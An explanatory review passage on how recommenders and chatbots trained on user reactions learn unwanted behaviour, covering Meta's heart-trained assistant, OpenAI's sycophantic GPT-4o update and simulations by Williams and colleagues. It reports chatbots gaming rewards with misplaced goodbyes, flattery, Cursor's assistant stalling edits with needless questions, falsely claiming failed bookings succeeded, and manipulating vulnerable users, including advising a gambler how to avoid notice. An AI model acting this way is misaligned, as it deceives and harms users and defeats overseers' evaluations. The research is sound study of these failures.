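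These learners came to hold back, which in the exercise app might mean sending fewer pushy messages. Krueger and colleagues stress that an algorithm's influence on its own data can be good, as when a collision alert makes drivers brake and so prevents the crash it predicted. But the same selection would equally favour a harmful influence if it raised the score.

They also built a simulated news recommender that learns to predict which article a user will click. Seeing an article at the top of the page increases a user's interest in its topic, and users who don't like what they see visit less. With selection among 20 learners, the predictions became accurate sooner, but users' interests also moved faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user remained, so some of the gain in accuracy can come from losing users rather than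 changing them. The extra shifts appeared only in learners that were more than 60 per cent accurate, so a test on weak models could miss them.

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues tried *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step. If the exercise app ran ten bandits, it could give each one a different tenth of the users every day, so no bandit collected the later taps from people it had influenced. Swapping worked well in the simple game but not in the news simulation.

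Companies do select by long-run measures. The short-video platforms in Jeunen and colleagues' study tuned their ranking weights this way. Such selection rewards both changes that improve the app and changes that make it harder to put down, because either may bring people back.

The incentive is probably weaker in practice than in the simulations. A company that keeps the best of ten models each month can only choose among the strategies those models found, and small lasting effects are hard to distinguish from noise. But a bandit's short-sightedness doesn't protect users if the people or programs around it select for long-term results. Gilbert and colleagues want operators of bandits to have a plan for monitoring the effects that the algorithm ignores.

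### Putting a price on changed preferences

Another approach lets the recommender plan ahead but penalises it for changing people. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes forecasting how a new policy would change users before deployment, and training the policy to avoid suspicious changes.

Nobody can observe a preference directly, so the researchers estimate preferences from users' choices. They train a neural network on records of what each user saw and chose. The network guesses the user's current tastes, and a fixed formula, the *choice model*, turns those tastes into a probability of choosing each item. Training adjusts the guesses until the predicted choices match the real ones. To forecast a new policy's effects, they let the policy pick items for a simulated user, use the network to simulate the user's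 choice, add that choice to the history and repeat.

They then need to decide which changes are acceptable. Rather than define a bad change, they name two reference points that they consider fairly safe. One is the user's initial tastes. The other is the tastes the user would have developed if the feed had shown items at random, which they call *natural preference shifts*. The policy's objective becomes

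score = engagement under current tastes + ν₁ × engagement under initial tastes + ν₂ × engagement under natural tastes

where ν₁ and ν₂ are weights that the designer chooses.

Suppose the cookery fan starts with a taste of 0.8 for cookery and 0.2 for politics, and a random feed would have moved her to 0.7 and 0.3. One recommender raises her taste for politics to 0.9 and shows her political clips. Another leaves her tastes unchanged and shows her cookery. On engagement alone, the first wins, 0.9 to 0.8. The other two terms measure how well the clips suit her original tastes and the tastes she would have had under a random feed. With both weights at 1, the first recommender scores 0.9 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 1.4 and the second scores 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.7 = 2.3.

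Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users who behave more predictably when they have certain tastes, which gives a recommender an incentive to shift users toward those tastes. The table shows the total engagement each policy achieved when trained directly on these users, calculated using each of the three sets of tastes.

| Policy | Current tastes | Initial tastes | Natural tastes |
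|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-term policy got the most engagement by driving users' tastes to one spot, and its choices would have been worthless to users judged by what they originally liked. The short-sighted policy pushed tastes in the same direction but less strongly, so a recommender can shift people's tastes without planning to. The penalty made the long-term policy much safer by both reference points. It also cut that policy's engagement by 30 per cent, to below that of the short-sighted policy without a penalty. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight, but it would matter to a company whose revenue depends on engagement.

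In practice an operator would have only estimates of users' tastes. For the unpenalised long-term policy, the three measures add up to 6.33 when calculated from true tastes and 8.91 when estimated by the network. For the penalised policy, the totals are 16.05 and 14.87 respectively. An operator relying on the estimates would still have picked the safer policy, but would have underestimated how bad the other one was.

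The method depends on several assumptions. The choice model has to be roughly right, although the estimates stayed fairly accurate when the researchers deliberately used a wrong one. The old records have to come from varied policies, or the network will have to extrapolate to feeds unlike any in its training data. A random feed also has to be a reasonable stand-in for life without a recommender. If creators mostly upload outrage, a random feed will mostly show outrage, and the method will count the resulting drift as natural.

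The penalty also can't distinguish manipulation from education. If the app introduces someone to jazz and she comes to love it, the penalty counts her new taste against the app just as it would a new hatred. Carroll and colleagues accept this drawback for the sake of caution. Kasirzadeh and Evans raise a related problem with any system that judges its recommendations by a model of a user's earlier preferences. If a person became interested in politics on her own, the system would keep giving her a feed that suited her old interests. Comparing her preferences with those predicted under a random feed helps only if the network can predict that she would have changed anyway.

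### What would count as evidence from a live system?

The claim that recommenders learn to change people because doing so increases their reward is based on simulations. In the simulations described here, the researchers built in the effect that made changing people worthwhile. Experiments on real users support the claim that live feeds find content people react to, and that they change some of people's views in the process.

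Those experiments found much smaller effects than those built into the simulations. The chance that Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated strong-left user clicks can rise from 40 to 75 per cent within 30 posts. On X, a week of extra hostile posts cooled people's feelings by 2.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale, and seven weeks of the algorithmic feed left affective polarisation unchanged. Gauthier and colleagues also cite studies of YouTube and Google's search engine that found little evidence of filter bubbles, in which an algorithm increasingly shows people what they already believe. The scales aren't directly comparable, but if feeds barely change people, a recommender has little to gain from learning to change them.

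Field experiments last only weeks, though, so they could miss a small effect that accumulates over years of use, as may have happened among X users who had been on the algorithmic feed long before the study began. Most live systems have also had little opportunity to learn to change people's tastes. The YouTube recommender that Chen and colleagues described counted rewards only within 4 to 10 hours, which is too short to credit a video with changing someone's tastes over a month.

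A platform could test the claim more directly by randomly assigning users to one of two recommenders for several months, one trained on long-run engagement and the other on immediate clicks. It would then give both groups the same feed. If the group from the long-run recommender engaged more, the difference would have to come from changes in the people, since the content would be the same. The platform would also have to count everyone who left, because otherwise the result could merely reflect who stayed.

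Even a clear difference could be a side effect of showing people content they liked, so it would not prove that the recommender had learned to change them for the reward. To test for that, the platform would need to train a third version that gets no credit for later engagement from the people it has influenced, for example by swapping users between recommenders, as Krueger and colleagues suggest. If the long-run recommender showed people things that drew less engagement at the time, and the third version did not, that would be good evidence that the long-run recommender was changing people to increase their later engagement. Outside researchers could not run this test, because they can compare feeds with a browser extension but cannot retrain the platform's recommender.

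## What did chatbots learn when they were trained on user reactions?

Unlike a feed, a chatbot writes what it shows people. In 2025, Meta and OpenAI each described training a chatbot partly on users' reactions. Both chatbots won more approval in tests, but both also behaved in ways their makers did not want. Meta's chatbot sometimes said goodbye to people who had just greeted it. OpenAI's chatbot flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days.

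### How a reaction becomes a training signal

A chatbot's language model builds a reply one piece of text at a time, assigning a probability to each possible next piece. Training on rewards changes those probabilities so that replies that earn high rewards become more likely. The conversation so far is the context, the reply is the action, and the user's reaction is the reward.

The exercise app can count the taps on each of its five messages. Counting doesn't work for a chatbot, because it rarely writes the same long reply twice and most replies get no reaction. The company instead trains a second program, a *reward model*, on old conversations and the reactions to them. The reward model estimates the probability that a user would react to a given reply in a given conversation. The chatbot then writes several replies to a stored message, the reward model scores them, and training makes the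 highest-scoring one more likely. No user sees these practice replies. Real reactions will increase only if the reward model's estimates are also accurate for the new kinds of reply that the training produces.

Companies more often train reward models on the judgements of paid annotators, who read two replies to the same message and pick the better one. This is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. Annotators follow written guidelines, while users can tap a heart for any reason.

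### Meta's hearts

Annotators may not want what ordinary users want, so Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained versions of Meta's AI assistant on the heart emoji that users can attach to a reply. Only about 0.1 per cent of messages get one. The team chose hearts over thumbs-up partly because hearts were more strongly associated with users staying active. A ten-percentage-point higher share of hearts on a new user's first day was associated with 8 per cent higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5 per cent for thumbs-up. This link may not be causal, since people who already like the assistant may both give hearts and come back.

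Meta trained the reward model on a million past messages, 100,000 of which had received a heart. On new data, the model scored a message with a heart higher than one without about 85 per cent of the time. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. But Meta had not trained any of those versions to raise the score, so this check covered only ordinary replies, on which a proxy like this score tends to work.

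The team then trained three versions that differed only in the weight on hearts. All three gave a weight of 0.7 to a helpfulness score and 0.3 to a safety score, both learned from annotators. In a live A/B test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | No hearts | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in heart rate, live test | – | +9.7% | +28% |
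| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies on a safety test | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

A million replies from the first version would get about 1,000 hearts, and a million from the aggressive version would get about 1,280. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the gain is 19 to 37 per cent for the aggressive version, a clear effect, and 0.7 to 19 per cent for the moderate version. Han and colleagues calculated both intervals as if every prompt came from a different person, so the true intervals are probably wider, and the moderate version's gain could be close to zero.

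The helpfulness score fell by about 4 and 16 per cent, but percentages of such a score mean little because its zero point is arbitrary. The difference between two scores is easier to interpret. Reward models of this type estimate the chance that an annotator prefers one reply to another as

1 / (1 + e^(−difference in scores))

If that scale holds here, the aggressive version's loss of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the original's replies about 56 per cent of the time. The loss is not severe, but it is noticeable, and it fits poorly with the study's introductory claim that hearts rose by up to 28 per cent "while maintaining helpfulness and safety".

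Training mostly changed the tone of replies, which became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Their length stayed about the same. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The reward model was poor at distinguishing true statements from false ones, so training on the heart score did not push the assistant towards accuracy.

### Why the assistant said goodbye

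Users often end a conversation by thanking the assistant and tapping the heart on its goodbye. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. The user may have been grateful for an earlier answer, but the data links the heart to the goodbye. The reward model therefore gave high scores to goodbyes, which a chatbot can produce at any point in a conversation.

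The aggressive version said goodbye at the wrong times. It said goodbye when a user typed gibberish, and again when the user typed more. Both versions trained on heart reactions also ended their replies with a follow-up question about half as often as the original, since a question keeps the conversation open.

The farewells can explain only a small part of the extra hearts. The share of replies containing "bye" rose by about two percentage points. If each of those replies got twice the usual number of hearts, the total would rise by about 2 per cent, and a farewell to someone who isn't leaving probably got fewer. Nearly all of the 28 per cent increase must have come from other changes, chiefly the warmer tone. It is much harder to tell whether that tone was an improvement. Some users presumably enjoyed it, and in emotional conversations it may have been what they needed, or only what they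 liked.

Han and colleagues saw reward hacking in the aggressive version but not in the moderate one, although the word "bye" had already become almost three times as common in the moderate version. They looked for reward hacking partly by reading replies, which they admit doesn't scale. They add that a reward defined by users is especially hard to interpret because no researcher decided what it should represent.

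Han and colleagues propose requiring replies to reach a minimum helpfulness score before they compete on hearts. In their set-up, each score had its own practice messages, so on the messages for hearts, a useless reply could win if it had the highest heart score. Suppose a user writes "hello" and the chatbot drafts two replies. "Hello! What can I do for you?" has a helpfulness score of 1.5 and a 2 per cent chance of a heart, while "Have a wonderful day!" has a helpfulness score of 0.2 and a 4 per cent chance. The farewell would win on hearts, but a minimum helpfulness score of 1 would rule it out. When a user really is leaving, the same farewell would count as helpful and could still win. They did not test this method, and its success would depend on how reliably the helpfulness model gave misplaced goodbyes low scores.

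### A preference for agreement

*Sycophancy* is the tendency of a chatbot to tell users what they want to hear. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines it narrowly as endorsing a false belief because the user has signalled that belief. Under this definition, a factual error that the chatbot makes with every user does not count. OpenAI uses the word more broadly, to include flattery and encouraging a user's anger or impulsive plans.

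Training on user reactions is not the only cause of sycophancy. *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) describes a study by Sharma and colleagues, who found sycophancy in five leading assistants. They also found that the human judgements used in training tended to favour replies that matched the user's views over accurate ones.

Repeated selection can make a behaviour common even when the reward model only slightly favours it. Meta's training kept the best of four draft replies. Suppose one draft in five flatters the user, the drafts are otherwise equally good, and the reward model scores flattery slightly higher. A flattering draft then wins whenever at least one of the four flatters, which happens 59 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8⁴). Training on the winners makes flattery more common among the next drafts, and the process repeats.

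### The GPT-4o update

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in early 2025. OpenAI had updated it several times, usually by testing many small changes separately and then combining them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April update changed memory, the freshness of the data and the handling of user feedback. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

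Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Suppose a user shares a weak business plan, and the main signal scores a frank reply three points above a flattering one. The thumbs signal adds two points to the flattering reply, and another change adds two more. The frank reply still wins by a point with either change alone, but the flattering reply wins by a point with both, so testing each change separately would miss the problem. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no weights or results for the separate changes, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs signal contributed.

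The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that, to choose which version of ChatGPT to release, OpenAI's engineers built many candidates and gave real users the few that scored best on intelligence and safety. Four employees said that users preferred the replies of one candidate, called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

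OpenAI therefore selected for user approval twice, first by training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and then by comparing finished versions on similar measures in a live test. That test was unlikely to expose flattery that users liked. Choosing versions by whether users return each day also resembles the outer layer of selection in Krueger and colleagues' simulations, so it can favour a model that leaves people wanting more.

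OpenAI's Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, said that HH felt off, and three employees told the Times that the team had opened an internal channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. In OpenAI's slightly different account, some testers found the behaviour slightly off, others worried more about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. Both accounts agree that OpenAI gave more weight to the figures than to the testers' unease. It had no test for sycophancy that could block a release, and its other tests looked good.

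The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained of absurd praise. When one user asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the *system prompt*, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

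Users liked HH on average in the test, but a vocal minority objected within two days of its release. A compliment that pleases someone reading it alone can also seem ridiculous when thousands of people compare theirs. The rollback only partly fixed the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, called GG, was among the recent updates that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described as too sycophantic. The company kept GG because it didn't want to lose its gains in maths, science and coding.

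### Who saw it coming?

Gretchen Krueger, a former policy researcher at OpenAI (not the Krueger of the simulations), had tested the company's technology years earlier, when the companion app Replika was using it. The model sometimes gave disturbing guidance about eating disorders and suicide. She told the Times that training chatbots to keep people coming back was risky, and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". She was speaking about engagement in general, so her remark doesn't show that anyone predicted what HH would do.

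Others had also foreseen this type of failure. A researcher had described the risk of sycophantic models in 2021, and OpenAI's rival Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, so the episode was foreseeable. But OpenAI had no measurement before the release that would have made this known risk a reason to delay it.

The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. HH was available for less than a week, so it probably doesn't account for most of these cases. The count also doesn't measure how many would have happened without the chatbot. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07 per cent of users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. An average approval rating contains almost no information about a group that small, and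 in simulations a chatbot can learn to treat such a group differently.

### OpenAI's repairs

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That might help if people come to regret being flattered. But users had already been more likely to return daily with HH, so a longer-term measure based on whether people come back could have favoured it too.

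In its May account, OpenAI made more specific promises. It would add tests for sycophancy to its release process, sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch, and treat problems of behaviour and personality as grounds for blocking a launch even when the A/B results looked good. These changes address the April decision directly, because they give the testers' judgement some power over whether a model is released.

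OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company also scored replies in realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the scores as part of the reward in training. On a fixed set of messages meant to tempt the model into sycophancy, GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's main model 0.052 and its slower reasoning model 0.040, where a lower score means less sycophancy. Early live tests of the main model found 69 per cent less sycophancy in replies to free users and 75 per cent less in replies to paying users.

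The live figures are more convincing because they come from real conversations. But a sycophancy score is also a proxy. If developers use similar scoring methods to train and evaluate a model, the model may learn to avoid only the kinds of flattery that the scorer detects.

A simple way to check whether a chatbot leans towards the user's opinion is to give it opposite opinions in separate conversations. For TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, a journalist told ChatGPT that social media had made people happier, and it agreed with only part of that. When she said that social media had made people lonelier, it replied "Broadly, yes". Each answer is reasonable by itself, so the possible lean is visible only when the two are compared. One informal pair proves very little, since the evidence may favour the second opinion, but a developer can run thousands of pairs.

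In October 2025, OpenAI released another update for people in distress, developed with more than 170 mental health experts. By OpenAI's own measure, the update cut unsatisfactory replies by 65 to 80 per cent. The company still faced commercial pressure. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the head of ChatGPT told staff that month that the safer version wasn't connecting with people. One of the company's goals was to have 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year.

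### Are companies still training on reactions?

Some companies train chatbots on user reactions, but at least one team at Meta has become wary of doing so. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, developed up to April 2025. The team built reward models for several reactions, including thumbs-up and whether the user carried on chatting within ten minutes, and judged them "unsuitable for direct optimization".

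Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries are common, a problem Han and colleagues had also found with hearts. They also gave it to the chatbot's eventual answer but not to the useful question that came before, so the reward model favoured long answers over questions. Reaction rates differed between activities, such as romantic role-play and making images, so the reward model could score the topic instead of the reply.

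Meta has reduced the direct influence of thumbs ratings on its chatbot's training, but the goal is still engagement. Nie and colleagues now use predicted reactions only as an extra score when choosing which sample replies the chatbot should imitate. Annotators provide the main reward, but they rank replies by how engaging they are, and Meta still tests new versions by their effect on engagement. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement.

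Version 12 was the exception. The reward model scored its replies higher than the previous version's in 70.7 per cent of comparisons on users' conversations, an unusually high figure, but in only 43.7 per cent on internal test conversations. Engagement fell by 2.9 per cent among people who used the characters at all. The team now treats a figure above 65 per cent as a warning, since an implausibly good score suggests that the chatbot is exploiting a weakness in the reward model.

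Version 12 also used far more emojis. The team tried hiding emojis from the reward model so that they could not raise the reward, but the average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps because the chatbot was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation. Correcting the reward may therefore not be enough to remove a pattern that is already in the data.

Daily Dose of Data Science reports that in March 2026 Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, described a system that learns from users and can release a retrained model every five hours. Its rewards depend partly on whether users keep the assistant's edits and whether they send a dissatisfied reply. In an A/B test, the share of edits that lasted rose by 2.28 per cent and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 per cent. A coder who keeps an edit has usually found that it works, so kept edits are probably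 a better proxy than heart reactions.

According to daily.dev, Cursor's assistant still learned to avoid negative rewards by issuing broken commands to its tools and by putting off edits with unnecessary questions, since a user can't reject an edit that was never made. Meta's assistant had learned to ask fewer questions because a farewell earned more hearts, so anyone who expected the same from Cursor's would have watched for the wrong habit.

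## Can a harmful strategy hide in a small group of users?

Users noticed the flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o update within two days because so many of them saw it. A chatbot that misbehaves with only a few people is much harder to catch. Suppose 2 per cent of users are *gameable*, meaning that harmful or deceptive replies can lead them to give positive feedback. If the chatbot gives these users harmful replies 80 per cent of the time and treats everyone else well, 1.6 per cent of all conversations are harmful. A reviewer who reads 100 random conversations has a 20 per cent chance of finding no harmful ones (0.984¹⁰⁰). If the behaviour appears in only one topic in a hundred, such as gambling, that chance rises to about 98 per cent.

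For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one harmful conversation, the reviewer would need to read roughly 190 conversations in the first case and 18,700 in the second. If she could pick out gameable users who were talking about gambling, three conversations would almost always be enough. But a company can track results for a subgroup only if it has thought of that subgroup.

A very small share of users can still be a lot of people, as with the estimated 560,000 ChatGPT users who showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) also estimates that 0.15 per cent of active users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in a given week. Platformer calculated that this is 1.2 million of ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users. These figures don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's condition, and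 the people counted aren't necessarily gameable.

Software can scan far more conversations than a person can, but when the target is rare, most of its alarms are false. OpenAI estimates that 0.01 per cent of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. In a million messages, a program that caught 90 per cent of those and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the rest would flag 90 real cases and about 10,000 others.

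### Training on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used simulated users to test whether training on user feedback would produce such a targeted strategy. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training, and put it in four settings.

| Setting | What the user wants | What the chatbot learned to do |
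|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful habit, such as gambling or drug use | Encourage the habit |
| Booking help | A ticket or a room, but the booking tool fails out of the user's sight | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on an action | Help deciding whether to try something risky | Leave out the risks |
| Political questions | A view on a contested topic | Agree, however extreme the user's position |

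Other language models played the users and rated the replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers treated the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They adjusted the chatbot to make replies like those in the top group more likely and replies like those in the bottom group less likely, then repeated the process with new conversations until ratings stopped rising. The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, suits user feedback because it doesn't need two replies to the same message.

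At first, every simulated user was gameable. Before training, the chatbot behaved well in almost all cases, but within a few rounds it began to behave harmfully, and its behaviour grew more extreme. In one example, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of selling medication from work to pay for lottery tickets. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and advised her on how to avoid notice.

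### Singling out 2 per cent

Not everyone wants encouragement for a harmful habit, so Williams and colleagues next mixed two kinds of user in the therapy setting. The chatbot received notes on each user, as if from earlier conversations. The notes implied that gameable users were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, and that the others were independent. The instructions for the ratings also differed. In conversations about overspending, for example, gameable users wanted the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend, and the others wanted it to tell them not to.

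Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. When the researchers showed it two users who differed only in the character traits that made one of them gameable, it encouraged that user and cautioned the other.

Being rare doesn't protect gameable users. Suppose they make up 2 per cent of a chatbot's users and rate an encouraging reply at 9 and a frank one at 4, while other users rate the encouraging reply at 2 and the frank one at 8. If the chatbot had to treat everyone alike, frank replies would average 7.92 and encouraging ones 2.14. If it can tell the groups apart, it gets the highest average, 8.02, by encouraging the 2 per cent and being frank with the rest. The harmful replies don't lower anyone else's rating, because nobody else sees them. They raise the overall average by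 only 0.1, so a manager watching that figure would probably miss the change.

The notes made the two groups easy to tell apart, so Williams and colleagues also tried other cues, this time with half of the users gameable. In one version, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster than with the notes about gullibility, perhaps because describing someone as gullible had made it more careful. In another version, there were no notes, and the users' messages revealed little about which group they were in. Telling the groups apart was difficult for the chatbot in conversations with one exchange but easy in those with two.

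In the hardest version, both groups had identical opening messages, so the chatbot could only tell who was gameable from the rest of the conversation. It gave harmful replies in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and 20 per cent of those with other users. At those rates, if only 2 per cent of users were gameable, 93 per cent of the harmful conversations would be with people who disliked them. Their low ratings would probably make the chatbot more cautious. The 2 per cent result therefore depends on fairly clear cues, though the colours show that a cue doesn't have to look like a weakness.

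### Tests and remedies

Williams and colleagues tested the trained models on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity. One test adds a user's own guess to a quiz question, another asks for feedback on work that the user claims to like or to have written, and a third looks for toxic endings to unfinished sentences. Training often had little effect on the scores, even when all users in training had been gameable. When only 2 per cent had been gameable, the scores were no different from those of the original model. The tests never triggered the harmful behaviour because their prompts didn't include notes about a vulnerable user, such as a dependent gambler.

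The team then mixed examples from public safety datasets into the training. This did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations, even when the safety examples made up 75 per cent of the data. It did improve scores on the public tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have wrongly concluded that the remedy had worked.

Filtering was somewhat more effective. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, removed conversations it judged harmful before they could be used as examples of good behaviour. The team tried giving this model a short instruction, a long list of principles, or a five-point scale of harm. They also tried using the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. These filters often reduced harmful behaviour, but none was clearly best.

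In the booking setting, filtering led the chatbot to stop claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead subtly steer people away from booking, for example by questioning their travel plans. The judge let many of these conversations through, even though the researchers had instructed it that users couldn't see the errors and that hiding one counted as deception. Travellers will eventually discover a false booking, but they may never learn that anything went wrong if the chatbot talked them out of the trip.

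In the therapy setting, the judge removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned to encourage harmful habits. It learned this from borderline replies that the judge had accepted. If a gambler rates the more encouraging of two acceptable replies higher, training favours encouragement, and the chatbot can then give replies more encouraging than any it learned from. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) notes that other researchers have since tried training rewards that specifically target deception, and signals from a model's self-monitoring.

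Williams and colleagues also asked a model trained with 10 per cent gameable users to write out its reasoning before each reply. In that reasoning, the model almost always presented harmful advice as good for the user and rarely stated an intention to exploit them. The written reasoning may not reflect how the model actually produces its replies, but a reviewer who searched it for admissions of bad intent would have missed most of the harmful cases.

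### How far does the simulation carry over?

Williams and colleagues aimed to show that targeting can emerge and don't claim to measure how common it is. Their booking tool always fails, and people who take the risk in the advice setting have a good experience and then rate the chatbot more highly. They found similar harmful behaviour in larger models, but even these, with up to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), are small by current standards. Training on conversations of up to ten exchanges was too unstable to show whether longer conversations make the problem worse.

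Real feedback is also much scarcer. The simulated users rated every conversation, while users of Meta's assistant rarely tapped the heart. If gameable users had given 2 per cent of the 100,000 hearts in Meta's training data, and 1 per cent of those hearts had concerned gambling, the reward model would have had only 20 such examples to learn from. That may be too few, though a service with hundreds of millions of users could collect many more.

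*LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) provides further evidence that a minority's feedback can affect a model. When 10 per cent of the users in the training data were biased, the model's deception rate rose from 26.9 to 30.5 per cent. Even 5 per cent lowered one honesty score from 47.8 to 44.9. These are overall figures, so they don't show whether the model treated the biased users differently.

In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 15 models, including several recent commercial ones, without training them on feedback. They first recorded which of two options each model recommended to a customer, then told it to promote the other one. In one case, an airline customer could take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. With no instruction, the assistant always recommended the refund. When told to promote the voucher, it used the customer's remark that money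 was tight as a reason to take the voucher.

The team checked for targeting by comparing customers who disclosed a weakness with customers who stated the opposite. Across the nine open models, the instruction raised the rate of exploitative replies by 10.4 percentage points more for people short of money than for people with plenty, and by 6.7 points more for anxious people than for calm ones. It raised the rate less for people who said they didn't understand the subject than for people who said they did. Twelve of the 15 models exploited distress or money trouble, while GPT-6.1-sol promoted the assigned option in at most 2.1 per cent of replies.

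The study shows that many current models can already use a disclosed weakness against someone, so training on feedback would only have to reward a skill they have. Because the models were following an instruction, it doesn't show that an optimiser would discover the strategy by itself. The study also gives a reason to doubt filters like the one Williams and colleagues tried. Judge models with no special training identified exploitative replies with at most 62 per cent accuracy on average, when guessing would get 50 per cent. Detectors trained for the task reached 79 per cent but did worse on kinds of weakness they hadn't been trained on.

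Experiments with real people suggest that their ratings may not reveal the problem either. Jiang and colleagues describe a study by Sabour and others, who gave GPT-4o advisers a hidden objective. Participants' odds of choosing the worse option rose five- to eightfold, but they still rated the advisers as helpful. Counting manipulative replies is an imperfect measure of harm too. Jiang and colleagues cite evidence from 10,101 participants that how often a model tries to manipulate people doesn't reliably predict how well it succeeds. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) therefore measures attempts and success separately, in experiments on public policy, finance and health with people in the United States, Britain and India.

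*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence from a live service. The study used software to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. It found a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality in 0.076 per cent of them, for example because Claude had confirmed a delusion. A reviewer reading 100 random conversations would have about a 93 per cent chance of finding none of these. In about one conversation in 300, the user showed signs of severe vulnerability. Moderate or severe risks of distorted beliefs, values or actions were more common when users were more vulnerable. These risks appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in under 1 per cent of those about software development, which made up about 40 per cent of use.

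In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe risks received a thumbs-up more often than average. So a live service has both a vulnerable minority and higher approval for some replies that could harm people, which are two conditions for the strategy in the simulations. But Sharma and colleagues only observed conversations, many of which involved users actively seeking validation, so they don't show that training on ratings taught Claude to treat vulnerable users differently. To test this, a developer could train one version of a model with user ratings and one without, then send both the same messages with and without signs of vulnerability.

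## Can a new policy be tested before most users meet it?

A company can test a new policy in two ways before launching it. It can use old records to estimate how the policy would have done, without exposing anyone to it, or it can try the policy on a small share of users and compare them with the rest. Many companies use the first method to choose which policies to test with the second.

### Estimating a policy from old records

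*Off-policy evaluation* means estimating how a new policy would perform from records made under an old one. A common method, *inverse propensity weighting*, uses the logged propensities to correct for the messages that the old policy favoured. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, give the estimate as

estimated reward = (1/n) × the sum over exposures of (ν/μ) × r

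where n is the number of exposures and r is the reward from each. The old policy gave the action it took a probability of μ, and the new policy would give the same action in the same context a probability of ν.

Suppose the old policy showed message A on 90 per cent of 1,000 visits and message B on the other 10 per cent. A got 90 clicks and B got 15. To estimate how an even split would do, the company counts each click on A about 0.56 times (0.5/0.9) and each click on B five times (0.5/0.1):

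(90 × 0.5/0.9 + 15 × 0.5/0.1) / 1,000 = 12.5%

The old policy's observed click rate was 10.5 per cent, so the even split looks better. In this simple case, the company could have reached the same estimate by averaging A's click rate of 10 per cent and B's of 15 per cent. The formula is more useful when both policies vary their choices with the context.

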